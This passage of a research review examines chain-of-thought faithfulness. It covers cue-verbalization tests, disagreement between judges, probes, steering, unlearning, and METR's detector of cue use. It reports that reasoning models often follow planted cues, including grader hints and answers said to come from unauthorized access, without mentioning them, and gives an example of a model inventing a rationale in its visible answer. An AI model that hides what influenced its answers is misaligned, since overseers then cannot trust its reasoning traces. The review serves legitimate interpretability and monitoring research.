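Those figures cover two models from early 2025. In March 2026, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA once without a cue and once with each of six cues, all of which pointed to a wrong option. Five of the cues were written out:

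| Cue | Claim made in the prompt | Switches to the cued option | Verbalization rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | tags in the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | the grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
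| Unethical | someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue put the target option first in the list without adding any text. The rates come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged all 10,276 traces that followed a switch under the five written cues. It counted 69.7% as acknowledging the cue.

These rates are not corrected for chance, but the reordered options allow a rough check. Moving the target to the top produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or 3.1%. If unrelated changes are about that common under the other cues, they account for more than a quarter of the switches under the consistency cue but about 6% under the unethical one. The corrected rates would be about 50% and 84%. The cues would stay in the same order, but the gap between these two would shrink by about 10 percentage points. The check is rough because reordering can itself push a model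 towards or away from an option.

The rate ranged across models from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had almost no relation to model size (R² = 0.07, using the parameters active for each token). Young concludes that training method and model family predict the rate better than size does. The data can hardly establish this for model family, because six of the nine families have only one model in the study. In each of the other three, the two models differ by 12 to 24 percentage points.

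A model's overall mention rate also depends on which cues it follows. The rate for Qwen3.5-27B was 96.4% with the grader cue and 24.2% with the professor's opinion. A model that followed the grader cue but ignored the professor's opinion would have a higher overall rate, even if it were no more likely to mention either cue when it followed it.

DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% from 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a different judging standard. The unethical cue, for instance, told the model to use the information. The two figures therefore don't show that R1 became more faithful.

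### The same traces under different judges

Young's other March 2026 study, the comparison of judges, isolates one of these factors by scoring the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first method searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and gave an overall rate of 74.4%. The second used the same patterns, then had three language models decide the unmatched traces by majority vote, and gave 82.6%. The third used the Claude Sonnet 4 judge and gave 69.7%.

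How much the last two methods disagree depends heavily on the cue. A Cohen's kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Cue | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Unethical | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| Grader | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

(The paper also lists rates by cue for the patterns alone, but they average about 82%, which conflicts with the overall figure of 74.4%. The rates in the table are consistent with their totals.)

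The models' rankings also changed with the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with patterns and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so 12 models are too few to tell how stable the rankings are.

When the cue was the professor's opinion, 883 traces passed the pattern search and the panel but failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only two did the reverse. In a typical disputed trace, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then claims that a careful analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern search accepts this mention, but Claude Sonnet 4, the stricter judge, rejects it because the model attributes its answer to the chemistry and not the professor.

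Both verdicts have some merit. A reader can see from the trace that the professor's opinion was in the prompt, which may be enough to raise suspicion. But the model had given a different answer without that opinion. If the opinion caused the switch, the claim of an independent analysis is misleading, and the trace is unfaithful about what the test measures.

The generally stricter judge was sometimes the more lenient one. It accepted a trace that called option D "most consistent with the expected format" as an implicit reference to the metadata, which seems generous. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any of the three methods is correct. Young recommends reporting a range across judges and publishing their full instructions.

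A small set of human labels in the December 2025 paper by Zaman and Srivastava shows how misleading a judge's accuracy can be. They labelled 100 traces by hand and compared their labels with two language-model judges. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Traces marked as acknowledging the cue | Of those, also marked by the researchers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 16 | – | – |
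| gpt-oss-20b | 14 | 5 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 87% |

The researchers found that 16% of traces verbalized the cue, so a judge that rejected every trace would have been 84% accurate. GPT-4o judged more individual traces correctly than gpt-oss-20b, but it would have reported a verbalization rate of 5%. The weaker judge, gpt-oss-20b, came close to the correct rate because it wrongly accepted about as many traces as it wrongly rejected.

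### Thinking text and visible answers

Reasoning models write a long thinking text and then a separate answer for the user. In a third study from March 2026, Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched each part for words related to the cue, using the same 12 models and 10,506 cases in which the model gave the cued answer:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
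| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Someone who reads only the answers would miss most of the references to the cue. For these models, the reasoning trace is the thinking text, so the trace can mention the cue even when the answer doesn't.

Young interprets some of the omissions as concealment, and a few examples fit that description. On a medical question with a wrong cue, DeepSeek R1's thinking included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported the correct option. Its answer then gave an argument for the cued option, about dilute urine, that was not in the thinking. But among the models with the highest thinking-only shares, the most common pattern was an answer with only the option's letter. The prompt asked for exactly one option, and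 a single letter leaves no room for a reason.

The search words may also exaggerate the gap. A long scientific argument can contain "consistent", "source" or "evaluation" without referring to the cue, and the thinking text typically runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances of an accidental match than the answer does. With the consistency cue, about 83% of cases contained a search word somewhere, but the Claude Sonnet 4 judge found an acknowledgment in only 35.5% of nearly the same set.

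Young suggests that in the 11.8% of traces with no match, the cue influences the model in a way it doesn't verbalize. Some of these traces may instead paraphrase the cue, and in others the model may have switched answers by chance.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Barez and colleagues cite the low rates from 2025 as part of their argument against treating a trace as an explanation. A trace that omits a cue the model used fails their requirement of completeness, and a cue can also make the written steps unsound or causally irrelevant. In one of their examples, the prompt for a trigonometry problem gives 4 as the answer. The model derives a cosine of 0.8, rewrites it as 4/5, and answers 4. They recommend using traces for communication, but not for interpreting a model without separate checks, such as interventions on its internal activity.

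Zaman and Srivastava object that the cue test does not distinguish unfaithful traces from merely incomplete ones, and that any compressed account of the computation must be incomplete. In their view, the test measures whether a model reports a known influence, which is useful but isn't the same as faithfulness.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace can give real insight, and they don't demand a one-to-one match between trace and computation. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful, and they also recommend further checks. They disagree about whether a trace can be faithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. The need to compress is a weak justification for leaving the cue out. A summary has to drop details, but the cue is the only planned difference between the two prompts, and if it caused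 the switch, no other fact explains why the model answered C instead of A.

Zaman and Srivastava support their view with three experiments on questions that need several facts. The cues were a professor's opinion, metadata, and black squares marking the suggested answer. Their counts give verbalization rates of 2% to 27% for the professor's opinion, depending on the model, and at most about 5% for the other two cues. The rates for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 mean little because most of its traces were empty or contained only end markers.

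#### Other tests on the same traces

The first experiment applied two other tests to the traces that didn't mention the cue. One was filler replacement, using a single set of three dots because non-repeating filler had done best in their earlier benchmark of edited models. The other trains the model to forget one written step at a time and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes after any of them. The table pools their counts over all tasks and cues:

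| Model | Answer changed with filler | Answer changed after forgetting a step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 24% of 4,570 | 26% of 3,155 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 41% of 745 | 76% of 400 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 48% of 273 | 77% of 122 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 4% of 890 | not tested |
| Qwen3, 32B | 26% of 587 | not tested |

Zaman and Srivastava emphasize that more than 50% of such traces count as faithful by other metrics in some models. The forgetting test gives this result for the two smaller Llama models. But with filler, most answers stayed the same for every model, and the largest Llama model's almost never changed.

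The tests don't contradict each other even when they disagree. When the dots replace the trace, the cue stays in the prompt. If the model then abandons the cued answer, the cue alone wasn't enough to produce it, which is evidence that the answer depended on the trace. But the trace still omitted why the model argued for that option.

#### More samples

The second experiment tests whether omissions disappear when a model gets more attempts. For each question, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces and kept the n traces that ended in the cued answer, c of which mentioned the cue. The probability that at least one of k traces drawn from these n mentions it is

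faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's opinion, Gemma reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two smaller Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, extra samples had little effect on most models. Zaman and Srivastava take the steep rise as a sign of incompleteness, and argue that randomly occurring mentions would produce similar growth for every cue.

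That argument doesn't hold, because the growth depends on how often a single trace mentions the cue. If each trace independently has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the probability of at least one mention in 16 traces is about 90%. If the chance is 0.5%, the probability is about 8%. Random mentions therefore produce a steep curve for one cue and an almost flat curve for another. The 13% and 0.5% used here are close to Gemma's single-trace rates of 18% for the professor cue and 0.5% for the metadata cue.

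The result does show that Gemma can mention the professor on most of these questions. But it is little help to someone who has only one trace, because a trace that omits the cue is still incomplete even if another would have mentioned it. The larger budget also allowed more traces, not longer ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether a tight length limit causes the omissions.

#### Effects through the trace

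The third experiment asks how much of the cue's effect passes through traces that don't mention it. Let x be the plain question and c the trace written for it, and let x′ be the question with the cue and c′ the trace written for that. If P is the probability of the cued option, the two effects, averaged over questions, are:

direct effect = P(x′, c) − P(x, c)

indirect effect = P(x, c′) − P(x, c)

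Measuring the direct effect means adding the cue to the prompt but keeping the trace the model wrote without it. Measuring the indirect effect means removing the cue from the prompt and supplying the trace the model wrote with the cue present.

With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three smaller models on all three tasks, though it was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the direct effect. The direct effect was generally larger with metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger with black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, so its traces made the cued answer less likely.

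These results show that a trace can omit the cue and still affect the answer, but they don't establish that the trace gives the model's reasons. A trace that argues for C and ends by stating C will raise the probability of C even if every argument in it is invented, and the model may only be copying the conclusion. Some of Zaman and Srivastava's own examples look like rationalisations, which can mislead the reader even when they affect the answer. In one, the cued trace reinterprets an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles.

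### Cues that a model has to work out

METR asks the more practical question of whether a trace contains enough information to reveal that the model used a cue. A model can understand that a professor favours A without writing any reasoning, so there is no strong reason to expect the trace to show it. But the model has to write something down to use a complicated cue.

METR created 131 cues. In one of the harder ones, a record of a software change gives the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve each cue without a trace. It called a cue trivial for a model if the estimate was 99% or more, and said the cue required a trace if the estimate was 1% or less. The three cues it took from Anthropic's earlier evaluation were trivial for every model tested.

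METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers instead of options, and kept only those that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly with the cue, the cue was almost certainly the reason. The cause of a single answer is much less certain in a multiple-choice test.

Ordinary prompts produced too few usable cases because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the cues more than 85% of the time. METR reports that Anthropic had a similar problem when it evaluated Claude Opus 4. To get more usable cases, METR used a rather unnatural prompt that encouraged the models to use the cues, and it acknowledges that this may also have made them mention the cues unusually often.

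It used two definitions of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the cue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that shows every major step from the cue to the answer, even if it gives a false source for the numbers. For example, if the cue is 7 + 8 × 2, a trace that calculates 8 × 2 = 16 and 7 + 16 = 23 but attributes the multiplication to a dream meets only the relaxed definition.

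The models weren't reliably faithful by the strict definition, even with complex cues. By the relaxed definition, METR found only three plausibly unfaithful traces among the 21,272 for cues that required a trace. The true number could be higher, because METR's researchers checked by hand only the traces that a language-model judge had marked as unfaithful. They could remove false alarms this way, but they would have missed any unfaithful traces that the judge had passed.

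METR also built a detector that was given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the cue. It caught 99.3% of the traces in which the model used a cue and correctly classified 96.2% of those in which it didn't. Even with trivial cues, which traces often failed to acknowledge, it caught 99% on average. A trace can evidently reveal that the model used a cue without saying so, for example when the answer appears after several failed attempts and doesn't follow from any of them.

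The comparison probably made detection easier than it would often be in practice, because the traces with cues came from problems the model couldn't solve and the traces without cues came from problems it had solved at least once. A detector could do well partly by recognising failed attempts, which would help less if a model used a cue on a problem it could solve without one. At these error rates, if one trace in 100 used a cue, only about 21% of flagged traces would be real cases, and the rest would be false alarms.

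METR's results are compatible with the low rates from 2025 because the two sets of experiments use different cues and different standards. METR's results support using traces to look for behaviour that takes extended reasoning, such as planning sabotage. They are weaker evidence that traces will reveal simple influences, such as a user's stated opinion, which need no working out.

### Reading a low rate and a high rate

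A low verbalization rate, corrected for chance and scored by a judge whose errors are known, shows that readers can't rely on the trace to disclose that kind of cue. If a model mentions a professor's opinion in only 25% of the cases where that opinion changed its answer, a trace that omits the opinion is weak evidence that it had no effect. The low rate doesn't show that the answer was independent of the reasoning in the trace, or that the model would also omit cues it can use only by writing out its reasoning.

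A high mention rate means that a reader will usually learn when this kind of cue has influenced this model's answer. The rest of the trace could still be false. A rate measured on planted cues is also weak evidence about influences that nobody planted, especially if developers have trained the model to mention such cues.

Even when the rate is high, a mention of the cue may not tell the reader whether it affected the answer. A model that began every trace by repeating the whole prompt would score 100% with a lenient judge, but it would mention the professor just as often when the opinion made no difference. The test can't detect this because it counts only the cases where the answer switched. Comparing the rate with how often traces mention the cue when the answer stays the same would help.

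Researchers can also test whether a model uses the cue it mentions. Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on arithmetic problems that came with a numerical hint. With ordinary training, the models increasingly followed the hint even when it was wrong, but still rarely mentioned it. Four changes to the training method made mentions much more common. The researchers then changed the hint's value, either in the prompt or in the trace, by reversing its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the hint in the prompt. With the modified methods, the influence shifted towards the hint as written in the trace, so the models were using the number they mentioned.

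## Comparing the tests with measurements inside the model

The proxy tests change the text that a model reads and record its answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine or alter the network itself. At every token, each layer of a transformer produces a long list of numbers, its hidden state, which later layers and later tokens can draw on. Three methods work on these states or on the parameters that produce them:

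- A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts something from a hidden state. The experimenter records hidden states for many questions and trains the probe to predict the answers that the model went on to give. If it succeeds with states from before the trace, information about the answer was already present.
- *Steering* checks whether such information can affect the answer. While the model writes, the experimenter pushes its hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with one answer.
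- *Unlearning* changes the parameters. The experimenter trains the model to find one written step less probable, then asks the question again.

### Answers that a probe can predict before the trace

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) applied the first two methods to five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes/no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism (such as a man at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone), whether a social action is acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement fits a description of the order of three objects.

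The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state x at the colon, just before the trace. Their probe is the difference between two averages,

w = (mean of x when the model later answers yes) − (mean of x when it later answers no)

and it scores a new question by how closely x points in the direction of w. They report the AUC, the probability that a question the model later answers yes gets a higher score than one it later answers no. Chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.

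For each model and task, they also took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the trace, first with dots and then with a minimally edited version that implied the wrong answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before the trace | Answer changed with dots | Answer changed with wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
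| Social actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Order of objects | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe predicts the model's answer even when that answer is wrong. The smallest Qwen model answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly when it wrote a trace, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.99. A probe that predicted the correct answer instead would have scored much lower.

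On the same task, every model changed more than half of its answers when given a wrong trace. In those cases, the model's final answer differed from the one a probe could decode at the colon. Cox and colleagues describe such a decoded answer as formed early but open to being overridden. A probe result can therefore agree with filler replacement and disagree with mistake insertion on the same questions, because only mistake insertion supplies reasoning that can override the early answer.

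Filler replacement and the probe give conflicting results on questions about the order of objects. The three models with the weakest probes, at 0.69 to 0.71, changed at most 2% of their answers when dots replaced the trace. Cox and colleagues treat removing the trace as a direct test of whether the answer existed beforehand, but the phrase "So the best answer is:" follows the dots, and the model can compute an answer there that it hadn't yet formed at the earlier colon. The probe may also have missed information that a single direction can't capture. Either way, an unchanged answer under filler replacement does not show when the model formed it.

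### What steering does to the answer and the trace

Cox and colleagues steered each model by adding αw, a multiple of the probe direction w, to the hidden state in one layer at every token after the prompt, with strengths α of up to 20 in either direction. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. The probe direction changed more answers than the random vectors did for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. The random vectors also changed some answers, but this levelled off at around half, the rate expected if the model were guessing. At high strengths, the output often contained no readable answer, and most of the runs had to stop early.

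Steering also changed the traces. One model first judged it implausible that the footballer Lionel Messi shot a free throw. Steered towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. Cox and colleagues call the first pattern confabulation and the second non-entailment, and use both to argue that w represents the answer. The model must still be able to reason if it can invent a suitable premise, so steering hasn't simply broken it. In non-entailment, the conclusion contradicts the model's stated premises, so it can't have come from them.

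The first argument covers only a minority of cases. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, a language-model judge classified 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment, but 108 as having both false premises and an unsupported conclusion. The judge gave the same label on a second pass 81.5% of the time. The comparison with random vectors is better evidence against a general breakdown.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the second argument. They kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly, without changing any earlier decision. Stopping the steering before the answer phrase would separate the two effects, but they leave this to future work. Even then, steering would show only that the direction can change an answer, not that it determines the answer when the model is not steered.

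In a smaller experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, the probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms, but steering along the probe's direction changed hardly any more answers than steering along random vectors. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models rely more on the tokens of the trace.

### When the answer settles and when the text reveals it

A probe can also predict the final answer at each point in a trace. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Theater* with two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each point, they compared the probe's prediction with those from early answering and from a monitor, a separate language model that read the trace so far and could decline to predict.

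A probe on one token at a time was right only 32% of the time for R1 on MMLU questions, where chance is about 28%. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token so far reached 88%. When the researchers trained this second probe on random labels, it did no better than chance. They take this as evidence that the probe reads the answer out rather than computing it, but nothing could predict random labels on new questions, so the control can't show which of the two the probe does.

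On MMLU, the probe and early answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. For a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the first step. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three predictions improved more gradually.

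They compare the probe with the monitor using the gap between their slopes, |Δprobe − Δmonitor|, where each Δ is the rate at which accuracy rises along the trace. For R1, the gap is 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it is 0.435 and 0.227, so the two benchmarks differ much less. Because the measure uses only slopes, a probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would score 0. They also instructed the monitor to treat a review of the options as neutral and to decline rather than guess, which delays its predictions.

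The probe and early answering agreed on the large models, which supports using early answering to measure when an answer becomes available. But in two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the accuracy of early answering fell in the second half of the trace while the probe's rose. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model interrupted partway through an argument may give an answer that suits the current step. If that answer differed from the final one, the difference would count in the early answering test as evidence that the model needed the rest of the trace.

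Boppana and colleagues also look for signs of real deliberation in the text, such as backtracking and sudden realisations, and write that these occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief. The counts are less decisive, because the signs also appear when the probe is confident throughout. In R1's MMLU traces, they made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed at least 90% confident, and 4.5% otherwise. For GPT-OSS, the figures are 5.3% and 9.6%. A phrase like "but wait" is therefore some evidence of uncertainty. Shifts in the probe did not consistently come before or after shifts in the text.

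Stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the model's accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens, so most of the later text was unnecessary for a correct answer. R1 may still have used that text when it was there, but Boppana and colleagues did not alter the traces to find out.

### Corrupted steps in brackets, logic and arithmetic

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* both alters traces and uses probes. Two of its three tasks are synthetic. In bracket matching, the trace contains a count of the open brackets, and the model names the next closing bracket. In the logic task, the model reasons about invented creatures from rules such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". The third task is arithmetic from GSM8K.

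The experimenters corrupted one step, for instance by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They then measured the margin between the best correct answer token and the best incorrect one, using the network's raw scores:

LD = (score of best correct token − score of best incorrect token) / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD before − LD after) / |LD before|

S is the typical spread of a model's scores and is meant to make models comparable. But it is the same before and after the corruption, so it cancels out, and NLDD is just the percentage by which the margin shrinks.

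| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching | 3.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Synthetic logic | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |
| Arithmetic | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |

(The paper's text swaps the logic scores of Llama and DeepSeek, but both of its results tables give the logic values above. For bracket matching, its second table gives slightly different scores of 0.6, 8.0 and 12.4.)

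Gemma answered 99% of the logic questions correctly, and corrupting the trace made it *more* confident in the correct answer. The paper concludes that Gemma's answer doesn't depend on its trace. But Gemma scored −52.5, and a model unaffected by its trace would score 0, so the trace evidently did affect Gemma's confidence. One possible reason for the rise in confidence is the form of the corruption. The paper's example changes "every wumpus is a zumpus" to "no wumpus is a zumpus", and a negative sentence may favour the answer "false" when that is the correct one.

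The study's main claim is that traces have a reasoning horizon, the step at which corruption has the greatest average effect, and that it lies 70–85% of the way through, with later steps contributing little. The table of horizons shows a wider range. For Llama and DeepSeek, the horizon on the logic task is step 16 of 16, so there are no later steps. On bracket matching it is step 9 to 11 of 12, and on arithmetic step 5 or 6 of 8 (elsewhere the paper gives the length as 6). Any set of averages also has a maximum, so finding one is not enough to show that later steps contribute little.

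The deletion makes these figures harder to interpret, as the paper acknowledges. A small effect at step 10 could mean that the model does not use step 10, or that steps 1 to 9 already determine the answer. A large effect at the last step could come from the model copying the final line.

The most striking probe result concerns Gemma on bracket matching. A probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, yet the model got none of the questions right. The paper describes this as information that the network represents but fails to use. The probe, however, works on the hidden state at the end of a step such as "stack depth is 2", so it may only recover a number that the text has just stated. That number is also not enough to answer the question, which requires knowing *which* bracket is still open. (It is unclear how Gemma has an NLDD on this task at all, because the study says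 it scores only questions that the model answered correctly.)

NLDD records only the loss of margin after a step is corrupted. In synthetic tasks, the rules determine which answer the corrupted step implies, so the experimenters could also have checked whether the model switched to that answer, as in the stricter version of mistake insertion.

### Unlearning one step at a time

Editing a trace's text doesn't remove the model's knowledge, so the model may fill in from memory what the experimenter deleted. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the knowledge as well. They have a model write a trace and split it into sentences. For each sentence, they train a fresh copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable. They update only one set of matrices in each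 layer, which earlier work had linked to stored facts, and use a penalty to keep the model's other predictions stable. They then ask for the answer without a trace. If forgetting any of the steps changes the answer, the trace counts as faithful.

The unlearning test measures a different property from mistake insertion. If a model writes an accurate trace but never uses it, as a skip-step network does when it writes down its own calculation, the trace fails mistake insertion but can pass the unlearning test, because the trace and the answer draw on the same knowledge. The unlearning test applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it excludes the questions on which the written steps mattered most. When Zaman and Srivastava used it on planted cues, they could include only cases where the model followed the cue even without writing a trace.

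Tutek and colleagues compared the unlearning test with mistake insertion, using four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four question sets. Unlearning marked more traces as faithful by over a percentage point in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and mistake insertion marked more by that margin in two. For Llama 3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning marked 40% of traces as faithful and mistake insertion marked 16%. They infer that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness, but the two tests measure different properties, so their rates can differ without either being too low.

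The value of the test depends on how precisely it removes a step. Depending on the model and question set, unlearning reduced the probability of the target step by 19–72%. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, and 95–99.5% of answers to other questions from the same set stayed the same.

That last control looks reassuring, but the test gets a new chance to change the answer with every step. The traces in one sample had about five steps each. If each unlearning changes an unrelated answer with probability 1 − s, the chance of at least one accidental change in five attempts is

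1 − s⁵

assuming that the attempts are independent. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, s is 0.957 and the result is about 20%, compared with the 31% of traces that the test marked as faithful. For Phi-3 on ARC Challenge, s is 0.995 and the result is 2.5%, compared with 39%. Damage to other knowledge could therefore explain much of the first figure but little of the second. The real rate could be lower, if the same fragile answers change each time, or higher, because a step shares more vocabulary with its own question than with others.

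Tutek and colleagues call their score a lower bound on faithfulness. An unchanged answer might mean that unlearning failed or that the model had another way to reach the answer, so the test misses some faithful traces. The bound holds only if the changes the test finds come from unlearning the intended step. Tutek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.935 between how strongly a step was unlearned and how often the answer changed, which they interpret as a sign of faithful traces. But collateral damage would also grow with stronger unlearning, so it could contribute to the same correlation.

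They then had a language model compare the traces written before and after unlearning, and it judged that 67–94% supported a different answer. The sample included only cases where the model's answer had changed both with and without a trace, so this result is less informative than it appears. People also rated how well 100 steps supported the answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning those steps. That fits the view that readers judge plausibility, but noisy unlearning scores would also produce a weak correlation.

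### Training on one test and measuring the others

If text-based tests and unlearning measure the same underlying property, a model trained to do better on one should also do better on the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* examines this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 40 traces, scored them with one test, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

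Each cell in the table gives the average change in a score compared with the untrained model, first for OpenBookQA and then for LogiQA. Text-based scores are changes in the probability of the answer, and the unlearning score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. The paraphrase score started slightly below zero, so small gains mean rewording had less effect.

| Trained on | Early answering | Mistake insertion | Filler replacement | Paraphrase test | Unlearning |
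|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.029 / 0.024 | −0.004 / 0.003 | 0.020 / 0.033 | −0.002 / 0.018 | 0.033 / 0.008 |
| Mistake insertion | 0.023 / 0.018 | 0.036 / 0.060 | 0.013 / 0.027 | −0.019 / 0.005 | 0.010 / 0.020 |
| Filler replacement | 0.030 / 0.013 | 0.011 / 0.008 | 0.018 / 0.025 | −0.003 / 0.011 | 0.040 / 0.026 |
| Paraphrase test | 0.023 / 0.007 | −0.005 / 0.021 | 0.020 / 0.015 | 0.009 / 0.018 | 0.021 / 0.018 |
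| Unlearning | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.003 / 0.021 | 0.020 / 0.022 | −0.019 / 0.005 | 0.048 / 0.032 |

Most of the changes are positive, and all are small. Scores on early answering and filler replacement improved together, as expected, since both tests remove text. Training on mistake insertion lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 runs. Some conflict between these two tests is unsurprising because they reward opposite reactions to an edit.

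The study concludes that unlearning is the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. This conclusion depends on leaving out one run, in which Llama imitated traces selected by unlearning on LogiQA and got worse on all four text-based tests in the table. Without that run, training on unlearning improved a text-based measure in 47 of 55 cases (85%), counting a fifth measure, CC-SHAP. With it, the figure is 48 of 60 (80%), slightly below the 40 of 48 cases (83%) in which training on text-based tests improved the unlearning score.

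The researchers calculated 95% intervals for two of the six pairs of model and data set, and report that 43 of 50 intervals exclude zero in each pair. Llama on OpenBookQA had 37 significant gains and 6 significant declines, with all of the declines on the paraphrase test. Gemma on LogiQA had 34 significant gains and 9 significant declines, and its unlearning score fell significantly in five of the eight runs trained on a text-based test. In one run, training on mistake insertion significantly lowered the mistake-insertion score. The intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

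Shared gains can also have causes other than faithfulness. The gains are measured against an untrained model, and accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every run, so any further training on these questions may have produced part of each gain. Early answering, filler replacement and mistake insertion also share a starting value, the probability of the answer after the intact trace, and anything that raises this value tends to raise all three scores.

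One of the study's examples shows how a score can improve without any clear change in how the model decides. The question was how we can see that fur colour is inherited. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B began by explaining that animals inherit it from their parents, which gave the answer away early, and the trace scored 0.00 on early answering. After training, the model went through the options one by one, reached the same answer and scored 0.96. The study describes this as less post-hoc rationalisation. But R1 also went through the options one by one in its "New World Order" trace, even though the probe predicted the answer with high confidence from the first step.
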